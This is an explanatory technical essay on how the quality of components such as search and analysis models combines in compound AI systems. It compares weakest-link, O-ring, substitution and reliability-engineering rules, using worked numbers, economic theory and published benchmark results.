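# Weakest-Link and Complementary Composition of Capabilities in AI Systems

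## What does it mean for an AI system to be as strong as its weakest part?

A composite system is an AI system with several parts. It either combines a language model (a program that takes in text and produces text, code or decisions) with the tools it calls, or divides a job among several models. Examples include a chatbot that searches the web before it answers and a coding agent that writes a program, runs the tests and tries again. A component is any part whose quality we can measure or change separately. In some composite systems the worst component determines how well the whole system performs, while in others a good component makes up for a bad one.

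Researchers mostly call a composite system a "compound AI system". The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces the phrase to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab, which described how performance gains increasingly came from systems of parts rather than from language models alone. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) sorts the parts into AI models, algorithms that route requests and combine results, and tools such as databases, search indices and code execution. An agent is a composite system that works in a loop, acting, taking in the outcome and acting again. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent consists of a model, a harness (the software that runs the loop) and a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools). A competent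 agent needs the harness and scaffold, but it also needs a capable model.

### One research assistant, five answers

Suppose a research assistant has a search component that finds documents and an analysis model that reads them and writes the answer. The search component has a quality of 0.6 and the analysis model has a quality of 0.9, where quality is the share of questions on which a component does its own job properly. How good is the assistant as a whole?

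We also need a composition rule to calculate the capability of the whole system from these two numbers. This rule is a function $C = f(s, a)$, where $C$ is the capability of the whole, $s$ is the capability of search, and $a$ is the capability of analysis. Five simple functions each give a different answer.

The weakest-link rule takes the minimum, so $C = \min(s, a) = 0.6$. This is exactly right when the same questions are hard for both components. For example, if the search component handles the easiest 60 percent of questions and the analysis model handles the easiest 90 percent, the assistant gets the easiest 60 percent right.

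The O-ring rule multiplies the two values, so $C = s \times a = 0.54$. The assistant still needs both components, but they now fail independently. Out of a hundred questions, the search component finds the documents for 60, and the analysis model gets 6 of those wrong. That leaves 54 correct answers, so the assistant performs worse than its weaker component.

The average, 0.75, suits a grader who gives half the marks for the sources and half for the reasoning.

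The other two rules apply to an assistant built so that either component can answer alone. The search component returns a direct answer, and the analysis model answers from what it learned in training. If the system always uses the component with the better record, the result is the best member's quality, $\max(s, a) = 0.9$. If a perfect selector picks the right answer whenever at least one component has it, the assistant fails only when both fail. With independent failures, that gives $C = 1 - (1-s)(1-a) = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.96$, which is higher than either component's quality.

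| Composition rule | Whole | Whole if search improves to 0.7 | Whole if analysis improves to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (weakest-link rule) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Product (O-ring rule) | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best member | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Either one suffices, perfect selection | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The right-hand columns matter more in practice than the first. A developer with the budget to improve one component by 0.1 should choose search under the minimum and the product, and analysis under the best-member and either-one-suffices rules. Under the average, the choice makes no difference.

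Calling 0.6 "weaker" than 0.9 makes sense here only because both numbers are shares of the same set of questions. In practice, a search component usually has a recall score from one test and a model has an accuracy score from another, so comparing the two scores doesn't show which part is weaker. The usual workaround is to swap one component at a time and measure how the whole system performs.

### Two meanings of "complementary"

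In economics, two inputs are complements when more of one raises the value of the other. The O-ring rule has this property because it multiplies the qualities of the components. If the analysis model has quality $a$, raising search quality by 0.1 adds $0.1 \times a$ to the whole, which is 0.09 when $a$ is 0.9 but only 0.05 when $a$ is 0.5. This effect, where improving one component raises the gain from improving the other, is called amplification. Multiplication also lets a weak component limit the whole. Even with a flawless analysis model, the assistant reaches only 0.6 when search is at 0.6, and 0.1 when search is at 0.1.

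In talk about teams the word means something else. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Small Group Development and Dynamics* quotes a definition of a team as a small number of people with "complementary skills", and what people usually have in mind is that one member is good where another is bad. That is substitution: strength in one place makes up for weakness in another. The either-one-suffices rule is the clearest case. There, raising search quality by 0.1 adds $0.1 \times (1-a)$, or 0.01 next to the strong analysis model and 0.05 next to the mediocre one. A good partner makes the improvement worth less. (In calculus terms, the cross-derivative $\partial^2 C / \partial s\,\partial a$ is +1 for the O-ring rule, 0 for the average and −1 for either-one-suffices.)

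Depending on who uses the word, "complementary" parts may be parts that make a weak one damaging to the whole or parts that make it harmless. The O-ring rule is both weakest-link and complementary, because the whole can never exceed its weakest component and every component also amplifies the others, so a choice between the two labels is badly posed. There are three effects to distinguish: a weak component can limit the whole, a strong component can substitute for a weak one, and components can amplify each other. The minimum is the pure case of a limit, the best-member rule is an extreme case of substitution, and the O-ring rule combines amplification with a limit.

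### The same rules for groups of people

Psychologists and economists worked through most of these rules decades ago for groups of people. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers often failed to distinguish what groups accomplish from what they could accomplish, and argued that the latter depends on the type of task. Branch (1971), in *Individual Versus Triadic Performance on a Multidimensional Complementary Task*, describes the types with examples. In an additive task, such as pulling on a rope, the members' efforts sum. In a disjunctive task, such as a mathematical puzzle, the most able member determines the result. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain, the least able member determines it. In a compensatory task, such as estimating what percentage of adults smoke, the result is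 the mean of the members' estimates, and individual errors roughly cancel.

Steiner's fifth type is the complementary task, and Branch's example is Jack Sprat, who in the nursery rhyme eats no fat while his wife eats no lean. The example shows how the two senses of "complementary" get mixed up, because both apply. Each Sprat covers the other's weakness, which is the team sense. It also takes both of them to clean the platter, so each one's appetite is worth more because of the other's, which is the economic sense. Both senses also apply to the research assistant in its original form.

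By 1972 the list had changed to additive, disjunctive, conjunctive and discretionary tasks, according to Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) in *Group Performance and Leadership*. In discretionary tasks, the group determines how to combine the inputs, as the University of Oregon's *Task performance* explains. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck use a roped party of climbers to illustrate conjunctive tasks in two ways. If the measure is speed, the party moves as fast as its slowest member, so the minimum is the correct rule. If the measure is whether everyone gets past a difficult overhang, and two climbers have independent chances of 0.6 and 0.9, the party's chance is the product, 0.54. The taxonomy counts both tasks as conjunctive, although they follow different composition rules.

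*Group size* (Jorgensen, 1973) gives the corresponding formula for disjunctive tasks, taken from work of the 1950s: if a share $q$ of people cannot solve a problem alone, then a share $1 - q^n$ of groups of size $n$ contain at least one person who can. With components of quality 0.6, two give 0.84 and three give about 0.94, so each new component adds less to the total than the one before. This is the either-one-suffices rule with equal members, and it gives only potential productivity. In Steiner's equation, actual productivity equals potential productivity minus losses from faulty process.

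Those losses can be large. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe an experiment that E. Paul Torrance published in 1954 with three-man crews from the US Air Force. When the pilot had the right solution before the discussion, the crew failed to adopt it in one case out of ten. When the gunner, who had the lowest status, had it, a third of the crews failed to adopt it. Someone in the crew had the right solution in both cases, so the difference was in how well the crew selected it. Branch had students rank fifteen items by their usefulness for a trek across the moon, first alone and then in threes. Men with high first scores improved by 8.8 points on average when they worked with two other high scorers, and did 9.7 points worse when they worked with two low scorers. Those who repeated the task alone hardly changed. Only seven men had two low-scoring partners, so the exact figure means little, but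 a weak member who merely adds nothing would not cause such a drop.

In economics, these rules were introduced to study public goods, which everyone in a community enjoys regardless of who pays for them. In Jack Hirshleifer's example, as Kovenock and Roberson retell it, each inhabitant of a circular island builds a stretch of dike, and the lowest stretch determines how well the whole island is protected from a flood. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a 1983 paper of the same name, writes this rule as $X = \min_i x_i$. The opposite is the best-shot rule, which takes the maximum and applies when one success is enough for everybody. Hirshleifer also gives a family of rules between the minimum and the sum, which rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give the smaller ones more weight. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would put the research assistant at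 0.66, limited mostly by its search component.

The product appears in neither list. It comes from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993.

### What the rule does to a forecast

Someone who wants to predict what a model will do once it has tools typically starts from scores for the model alone. The composition rule then does much of the work, often without anyone having chosen it. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, gives a stark illustration with ten published ability scores for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. These are abilities inside one model and not separate components, but the arithmetic is the same. The arithmetic mean of the ten scores is 58 percent, the geometric mean 16 percent and the harmonic mean 0. All three belong to one formula, the generalised mean

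$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

in which a lower $p$ lets strengths offset weaknesses less, until at $p \to -\infty$ only the minimum is left. For the research assistant it runs from 0.75 at $p = 1$ through 0.72 at $p = -1$ down to 0.6. It never reaches 0.54 or 0.96, since a mean cannot fall outside the range of its inputs.

The 16 percent figure is suspect. One of the ten scores, for storing long-term memories, is zero, so the true geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of one in a million, and a floor a thousand times lower would have halved the result to 8 percent.

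Real research assistants allow a better test. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, collected 830 hard questions and a fixed library of about 100,000 documents, so that they could change the search component while keeping the language model, or the reverse. One of their search components was BM25, a classic method that matches keywords. Another was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and compares those. With two OpenAI models the accuracies were:

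| | Keyword search | Neural search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

Even without the figure for GPT-5 with neural search, the other results rule out both the strict minimum and the product. Starting from GPT-4.1 with keyword search, improving either the search component or the model raises accuracy, whereas under the minimum at most one of those changes could help. Neural search multiplied GPT-4.1's accuracy by 2.4, and under the product rule the same factor would put GPT-5 at 136 percent. Adding the same 20.8 points instead predicts 76.7 percent for GPT-5, and multiplying the failure rates, as in the either-one-suffices rule, predicts 66.7 percent. The actual figure lies between those two predictions.

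That pattern looks like partial substitution. Better search helped the stronger model less, and the 100 percent ceiling on accuracy does not fully explain the difference, because neural search multiplied the odds of a right answer by 3.2 for GPT-4.1 and by only 1.9 for GPT-5. A likely reason is that GPT-5 made up for some of the poor search by trying again after a poor result. With keyword search, it made about 23 search calls per question, while GPT-4.1 made about 10. Repeated searching does not fully make up for poor search, however. *AgentIR* (2026) describes a search component that has access to the agent's reasoning. On the same benchmark, this component raised the accuracy of another research agent, Tongyi-DR, by 17.6 points to 66.3 percent, with no change to the language model.

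Other systems behave more like the island with the low dike. *MEMTIER* (2026) examines a memory system for long-running agents, in which a search component finds past sessions for a language model to read. Accuracy was 0.35, and rose to 0.55 when the researchers gave the model the correct sessions directly. Under the O-ring rule, this implies a search quality of about 0.64 (0.35 divided by 0.55), so a perfect reader would raise accuracy to 0.64. *MEMTIER* instead concludes that a larger language model cannot raise accuracy at all while this search component stays in place, which is the weakest-link prediction. The search component uses BM25, the same keyword method whose limits GPT-5 partly overcame, so the search component alone cannot determine which rule applies.

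A single system can also combine its parts by more than one rule. *DUDA-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents diagnose urban problems from several kinds of data, includes an experiment that removes components one at a time. When the agent could not run code, its workflow score fell from 28.5 to 13.7 percent, so it could partly do without that ability. Without the field-specific tools, the score fell to zero, which could not happen if the score were an average and the remaining components contributed anything.

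## How does the O-ring production function differ from a strict weakest link?

The O-ring rule is named after the seals in the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature at launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses the accident to introduce a production function (a formula that gives output from inputs) for work in which a mistake in any one task can sharply reduce the value of the product. Kremer's formula multiplies the qualities of the parts, while a strict weakest-link rule takes their minimum, so the two rules lead to different advice.

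### The formula and its assumptions

A firm makes a product in $n$ tasks, with one worker on each. If worker $i$ has quality $q_i$, expected output is

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB,$$

where $k$ is the firm's capital, $\alpha$ is an exponent that sets how much extra capital helps, and $B$ is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone performs perfectly. For a composite system with fixed hardware, everything outside the brackets is a constant. Setting that constant to one gives $C = s \times a$, the O-ring rule for the research assistant with search at 0.6 and analysis at 0.9.

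Kremer defines a worker's quality, $q$, as the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker does the task. A worker with a $q$ of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise make the product worthless, or might always reduce its value by 5 percent. Kremer treats the two cases as equal because firms in the model care only about average output. A benchmark that accepts only flawless results would give the first worker 95 percent and the second zero, so a pass rate measures $q$ correctly only for components that either succeed fully or fail completely.

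The O-ring model depends heavily on two further assumptions, that mistakes by different workers are independent and that a firm cannot substitute quantity for quality. For example, two mediocre chefs, copywriters or quarterbacks cannot replace one good one.

The O-ring formula can also give the same result whether a job counts as one task or several. In Kremer's example, a waiter's job can be one task with a quality of 0.97 or three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with a quality of about 0.99 each. The product is 0.97 either way, but the minimum rises from 0.97 to 0.99 when the job is split, so a weakest-link rule gives no definite answer until someone decides what counts as a component.

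### What an improvement is worth

To find the value of a small improvement in one component, differentiate the whole with respect to that component:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} q_j = \frac{C}{q_i}.$$

The marginal value of a component's quality is the system's output divided by that quality. This is 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9 for search and 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6 for analysis, which is why adding 0.1 to search raised the assistant's output by 0.09, while adding 0.1 to analysis raised it by only 0.06. This favors spending the budget on the weaker component, but spending on the stronger one still raises output, which it would not do under the minimum.

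Which component is better to improve also depends on what we count as an equal improvement. Under the O-ring rule, the same percentage increase has the same effect whichever component receives it. Raising either one by 10 percent of its own value, search to 0.66 or analysis to 0.99, brings the assistant to 0.594. If one round of work instead halves a component's failures, improving the weaker component helps much more. Raising search to 0.8 brings the assistant to 0.72, while raising analysis to 0.95 brings it only to 0.57.

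So whether to fix the weakest part first depends on what each improvement costs as well as on how the parts combine. If raising search quality by 0.1 costs more than 1.5 times as much as raising analysis quality by 0.1, a developer with an O-ring system should start with the analysis model, even though it is already the better part. With a strict weakest link, starting there would not be worthwhile at any price, because improving the analysis model adds nothing while search is the weaker part.

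Differentiating again, with respect to a second component, gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial q_i\,\partial q_j} = \frac{C}{q_i q_j} > 0.$$

This positive cross derivative is amplification for any number of components, and it also works in reverse. Kremer imagines an economy in which worker quality falls by half in two occupations, machine maintenance and accounting. Production drops by 75 percent, and so does the value of extra skill in every other occupation, which gives those workers less reason to train. Under the minimum, if all tasks start at equal quality, halving the quality of one halves output, and halving a second has no further effect.

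### Who should work with whom

Kremer derives three results about assignment from the sign of that cross derivative and from the order of the tasks.

Suppose a developer has two search components and two analysis models, and wants to build two assistants. One component of each type succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.9. Pairing like with like gives an expected 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 correct answers when each assistant gets one question. Mixing gives 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08. The difference is the product of the two quality gaps, $(0.9 - 0.6)(0.9 - 0.6) = 0.09$. It has this form for any other numbers, so pairing by quality always gives the higher total. In a labour market, bidding produces this sorting. A firm with excellent workers in all tasks but one gains the most from an excellent worker in the last task, so it offers the highest wage. Kremer uses this to explain why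 secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks.

The minimum leads to the same sorting, since total output is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 with like pairs and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 with mixed ones. Evidence that good workers end up together therefore supports a positive cross derivative in general but does not distinguish the O-ring rule from a strict weakest link. Kremer concedes that each of the patterns in the paper may have other causes.

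The second result concerns production in stages, where workers can spot a ruined item and stop spending effort on it. In Rembrandt's workshop one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and the master added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. Let $p_i$ be the price of the item after stage $i$, which rises from stage to stage. A firm at stage $i$ buys an item for $p_{i-1}$ and sells it for $p_i$ with probability $q$, so competition pushes the wage to $q p_i - p_{i-1}$. Now suppose that a later stage $i$ has a worse worker than an earlier stage $j$. If the two swap places, their joint income changes by

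$$(p_i - p_j)(q_j - q_i) > 0.$$

Both brackets are positive, so the swap is beneficial and the best workers end up in the later stages, where a mistake destroys more finished work.

In a two-stage system that discards failures after each stage, with components that succeed at rates of 0.9 and 0.6, a finished item takes an average of 1 / (0.9 × 0.6) = 1.85 runs of the first stage, whichever component goes first. The second stage takes 1.11 runs with the 0.9 component and 1.67 with the 0.6 component. Putting the better component last therefore cuts the total from 3.52 runs to 2.96, or by 16 percent. If the better component costs five times as much per run, this order cuts the total cost by 32 percent.

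The third result reverses the first. When two pilots share one critical task and the second takes over if the first fails, the either-one-suffices rule applies, and its cross derivative is negative. A strong backup adds less when the first pilot is also strong, so the best pilots should fly with the worst. Two mixed crews have success probabilities that sum to 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92, while those of a strong crew and a weak crew sum to 0.99 + 0.84 = 1.83.

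### A single family of rules

Economists have a standard function that runs from easy substitution to none. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces its introduction to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". For two components with equal weights it is

$$C = \left(\frac{s^{\,p} + a^{\,p}}{2}\right)^{\nu/p}, \qquad \text{elasticity of substitution} = \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

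With $\nu = 1$, this is the generalised mean that Fourati applied to GPT-5's ability scores. The exponent $\nu$ sets returns to scale, so doubling both inputs multiplies output by $2^{\nu}$. As $p$ approaches 0, the limit is the geometric mean, a case of the Cobb-Douglas function. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, the limit is the minimum, or Leontief function, in which inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels.

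| Rule | $p$ | Elasticity of substitution | Whole at 0.6 and 0.9 | Gain from 0.1 more search | Gain from 0.1 more analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | infinite | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Geometric mean (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 1 | 0.735 | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.068 | 0.030 |
| Minimum (Leontief) | −∞ | 0 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Product (O-ring rule), $\nu = 2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.540 | 0.090 | 0.060 |

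The elasticity determines how strongly a rule favours improving the weaker component. For very small improvements, a gain in search quality raises output $(a/s)^{1-p}$ times as much as an equal gain in analysis quality. With these numbers, the ratio is 1 for the arithmetic mean, 1.5 for the geometric mean and the product, 2.25 for the harmonic mean, and infinity for the minimum.

In the table, a strict weakest link has an elasticity of substitution of zero, while the O-ring rule has an elasticity of one. Under the O-ring rule, a stronger component can therefore make up for a weaker one. An assistant with search at 0.6 and analysis at 0.9 is about as good as one with both at 0.735. This compensation soon reaches a limit because no quality can exceed 1. If search falls from 0.6 to 0.54, only a perfect analysis model can restore the assistant's original quality, and if search falls further,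 no improvement in analysis is enough.

Yet the O-ring rule gives the lowest value in the table because of returns to scale: the product is the square of the geometric mean. Charles Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, objects to this feature. If workers in rich countries never fail and workers in poor countries succeed at each task half the time, multiplying success rates across five tasks makes rich countries 32 times as productive. The geometric mean makes them only twice as productive, although a single zero still reduces output to zero. Jones considers the stronger version arbitrary, and it may be as a theory of national income. Kremer treats the degree of returns as an empirical question and shows that the matching result still holds when returns diminish. For a composite system that must get every step right, however, independent failures determine the exponent,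 because the probability that all steps succeed is then the product of their individual success probabilities.

Jones also writes that Kremer's approach can be viewed as Leontief, the most extreme form of complementarity. That description fits the quantities of tasks, because each product needs every task done once and doing one task twice does not replace another. It is consistent with the table because the qualities of the tasks still multiply.

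### Weak links and substitutes in one economy

Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, models an economy in which the same goods combine by two different rules. Firms use some of each good as an input, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and households consume the rest, with an elasticity of 3. For example, a bank or a chip designer can hardly work without computers, but someone who wants entertainment can watch television or ride a bicycle instead. The same component can therefore follow different composition rules in different uses.

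An economy can also soften a weak link by moving resources towards it. Suppose output is the smaller of the amounts of work produced by search and analysis, and each unit of effort yields 0.6 in search and 0.9 in analysis. Splitting two units of effort evenly gives min(0.6, 0.9) = 0.6. Putting 1.2 units into search and 0.8 into analysis makes both produce 0.72, the harmonic mean of 0.6 and 0.9. Jones proves that, in general, when capital and labour can move freely, productivities that would otherwise combine by the minimum combine by the harmonic mean.

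Consumption, by contrast, can favor the most productive sectors. In the limit where final goods are perfect substitutes, people consume only the good that the economy makes most productively, so the maximum replaces the average. For example, half of an economy's sectors might have a productivity of 0.6 and half 0.9, with inputs from other firms making up half the value of production. If resources are spread evenly, overall productivity is the average times the minimum, 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. With the best allocation, it is the maximum times the harmonic mean, 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648, so output is 44 percent higher even though no sector has become more productive.

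This mobility may explain why the choice of rule matters less in Jones's numerical results than the saying about a chain's weakest link suggests. The baseline compares a rich country modelled on the United States with a poor one modelled on China and India. Adding intermediate goods raises the income ratio between them from 4.7 to 29, a factor of 6.2. The factor would be 5.5 with a Cobb-Douglas function for inputs and 6.8 with a function close to Leontief. Most of the effect arises because goods are used to make other goods, so low productivity in one sector lowers output in the others. The ratio of 29 is higher than the actual ratios in 2000, which were about 9 for China and 15 for India, and Jones acknowledges that the degree of complementarity among inputs is poorly known.

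A composite system can reallocate in the same way if it can put more effort into its weak component. GPT-5 did something like this when it made 23 searches per question with a poor search component. But the harmonic mean assumes that doubling the effort doubles the result, and a search method that cannot find a document on the first attempt may not find it on the tenth.

### Which assumptions hold for software

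Kremer wrote about workers, who can hold one job at a time and cost as much for a second attempt as for the first. But a developer can copy an AI model into any number of systems and rerun it for little money.

This most weakens the assumption that quantity cannot replace quality. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) let small coding models write eight programs per problem, used visible tests to choose one, and scored the choice on hidden tests. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model matched a 32-billion-parameter model that had a single attempt (77.8 against 77.9 percent). On three others it beat the larger model, by as much as 62.7 to 56.6 percent. It also ran 1.3 to 5.9 times faster. A model spends much of its text-generation time moving its parameters out of memory, and eight parallel attempts can share one such move.

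Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, divides an economy into O-ring jobs and "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one. A good set of tests makes a coding task more like a foolproof job, though not completely. Eight attempts by a 3-billion-parameter model scored below the large model on two of the four benchmarks, with 19.8 against 27.1 percent on the hardest. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that better selection cannot help when none of the attempts is right, which was the case for most of the remaining failures in its main experiment on repairing real software. Tests that pass wrong programs are another limit, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, because of them, the best number of attempts is often small.

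Retrying a component raises its quality, but component qualities still multiply. If the research assistant could run its search twice, with independent attempts and a perfect check of the results, search quality would rise from 0.6 to 0.84, and the assistant's overall quality would rise from 0.54 to 0.84 × 0.9 = 0.756.

Copying also removes the scarcity behind the matching result, because both assistants can have the good analysis model. A weaker form of matching returns when better models have higher prices. Upgrading search from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the product of the two scores by 0.27 for an assistant whose analysis model is at 0.9, but by 0.18 for one whose analysis model is at 0.6, so at some prices the upgrade is worth buying only for the better assistant. Price differences between models can be large. *Planner-as-Router* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus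 4.7 at five times the price per token of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

A model's quality differs from task to task, so matching by quality can also mean using different models for different steps. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first locates an arithmetic problem in a table of 200 entries and then solves it. Claude 3.5 located every problem but made errors in solving them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro made errors in locating problems but not in solving them. Each model did poorly when it handled both steps, but the system made no mistakes with Claude as locator and Gemini as solver. Both the product and the minimum predict this result, since under either one the system succeeds only if both steps do.

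The advice to put the best component last has mixed support. Singh and colleagues tried several placements of their strongest model in 54 office tasks, such as querying databases and reconciling records. Excluding one class of tasks on which every arrangement scored zero, accuracy was 25.4 percent with the strong model only on the final steps, 28.5 percent with it only on the first steps, and 29.0 percent with it everywhere. The margin of error is about six points, so these differences are too small to rank the arrangements. The results give no sign that late steps matter more. They might not, because Kremer's argument requires workers to notice a spoiled item before the next stage begins, and a wrong but well-formed database result travels on unnoticed. *Dr. MAS* (2026) offers a more favourable case, a search system that kept a 7-billion-parameter model as its top-level verifier and used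 3-billion-parameter models for searching and answering. Performance stayed close to that of a system with the larger model in every role, and the cost fell by 41.8 percent. The verifier judges work that the system has already spent computation on, which is the same reason Kremer gives for putting good workers late, although a supervisor is not quite a final stage.

Assuming that failures are independent is safer for tasks in sequence than for backups. If search succeeds on 60 percent of questions and analysis on 90 percent, both succeed on between 50 and 60 percent, depending on how much their failures overlap. Independence gives 54 percent, which is off by at most 6 percentage points. The weakest-link rule gives 60 percent, which is correct when analysis fails only on questions where search also fails. For two backups with the same success rates, both fail on 4 percent of questions if failures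 are independent, but on 10 percent if they overlap completely.

Real models that do the same job often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models miss a question, they choose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where small models estimate unknown quantities, the average errors of two models on the same items correlate at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme items. A developer who adds a second model as a backup should therefore expect a smaller gain in reliability than the formula for independent failures predicts.

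Kremer's formula also treats each worker's quality as independent of what the others do. This assumption fails when one model works from another's output, as an executor works from a planner's instructions. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, split arithmetic word problems into four stages and planted a wrong value in the first. When each later stage received only the message before it, three of the four models kept between 23 and 37 percent of their fault-free accuracy. When the later stages also received the original problem, those three kept about 70 percent. The fault had no detectable effect on the fourth model, which did badly even without it. The later stages could redo some of the ruined work when they had the original problem, so their effective quality depended on the information they received.

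The waiter example relies on Kremer's assumption that dividing a job into smaller tasks creates no new mistakes, which did not hold in the same experiment. With no planted fault, Qwen3-14B solved 83.3 percent of the problems in a single call but only 56.7 percent through the four stages. When all the stages could read the original problem, it solved 86.7 percent, so the drop came from information lost between stages. A developer who measures each stage on perfect inputs and multiplies the scores will miss this drop.

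## What does reliability engineering say about parts in series and in parallel?

Reliability engineers also multiply success rates, but only for parts that must all work. They draw a system as a block diagram, in which each block is a part and the system works if working blocks connect one side of the diagram to the other. Parts in series lie on a single path, so all of them must work. Parts in parallel lie on alternative paths, so one working part is enough. The arrangement therefore determines whether one part's failure stops the system or another part can make up for it.

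### The formulas

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, sets out the basic models. If part $i$ works with probability $p_i$, which engineers call its reliability, then

$$R_{\text{series}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad R_{\text{parallel}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

These are the O-ring rule and the either-one-suffices rule. A k-out-of-n system works as long as any $k$ of its $n$ parts work. With identical parts of reliability $p$,

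$$R = \sum_{r=k}^{n} \binom{n}{r} p^{r} (1-p)^{n-r}.$$

A $k$-out-of-$n$ system is a series system when $k = n$ and a parallel system when $k = 1$. A majority vote among three parts is a 2-out-of-3 system. Its reliability is 0.972 if each part's reliability is 0.9, 0.648 if each is 0.6, and 0.352 if each is 0.4, so voting raises reliability when each part is right more than half the time and lowers it when each is right less than half the time.

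All of these formulas assume that parts fail independently. In course notes from James Madison University (JMU), the state of a series system is the minimum of its parts' states, where 1 means a part works and 0 means it fails. So the weakest-link rule always holds for parts in series on any single question, and the product appears only as an average over many questions with independent failures.

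Real diagrams mix the two structures. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, uses an example with one part in series with a parallel pair. To find its reliability, work out the pair, treat it as a single block and multiply:

$$R = p_1\,[1 - (1-p_2)(1-p_3)].$$

This diagram shows the research assistant that runs its search twice. The pair of searches has a reliability of 0.84, and the whole system has a reliability of 0.756. Adding more searches cannot raise the system's reliability above 0.9, because every path goes through the single analysis model, which has a reliability of 0.9.

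### Which part to improve

Engineers measure how much a part matters by its Birnbaum importance, the derivative of the system's reliability with respect to that part's reliability. Rausand shows that this equals the probability that the part is critical, meaning that, given the state of the other parts, the system works if and only if this part works. If search and analysis are in series, search is critical whenever analysis works, so its importance is 0.9, the probability that analysis works. If they are in parallel, search is critical only when analysis fails, so its importance is 0.1.

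| | Importance of search (0.6) | Importance of analysis (0.9) | Gain from perfect search | Gain from perfect analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Parallel | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In series, it is better to improve the weaker part. In parallel, it is better to improve the stronger part, but this depends on what counts as an equal improvement, as the last two columns, which Rausand calls improvement potential, show. Making either part perfect makes the whole parallel system perfect, and halving either part's failures raises the system's reliability from 0.96 to 0.98. Equal percentage cuts in failures have the same effect on a parallel system whichever part they occur in, just as equal percentage gains in success do in a series system. A developer whose typical round of work halves a component's failures therefore has no reason to prefer either part in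 parallel.

### Duplicating the weakest part

Suppose the assistant also has a component that rewrites the user's question as a search query, with a reliability of 0.95. The three parts in series have a combined reliability of 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.513. Search is the most important part, at 0.855, so the developer adds a second search component of the same quality in parallel. If the two fail independently, the assistant's reliability rises to 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.718. The analysis model is now the most important part, at 0.798, while each search component has an importance of 0.342. Even improving both search components at once would raise the assistant's reliability by only 0.684 per unit of improvement in each.

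Two search components that use the same index will often miss the same document. This is a common-cause failure, one that hits several supposedly independent parts at once. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor method, in which a share $\beta$ of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables all the copies together. If each of $n$ copies fails with probability $q$, the group fails with a probability of roughly

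$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^n.$$

With $q = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a pair fails with probability 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24, and the assistant reaches 0.65 instead of 0.718. (The formula is an approximation for rare failures. An exact count gives 0.25 and 0.64.)

| Search components | Assistant, independent failures | Assistant, half of failures common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.718 | 0.650 |
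| 3 | 0.800 | 0.677 |
| Unlimited | 0.855 | 0.684 |

The common cause acts like an extra part in series, with a reliability of $1 - \beta q$, that adding more copies cannot bypass. The second search component still gives most of the improvement it could, but the third adds less than 0.03.

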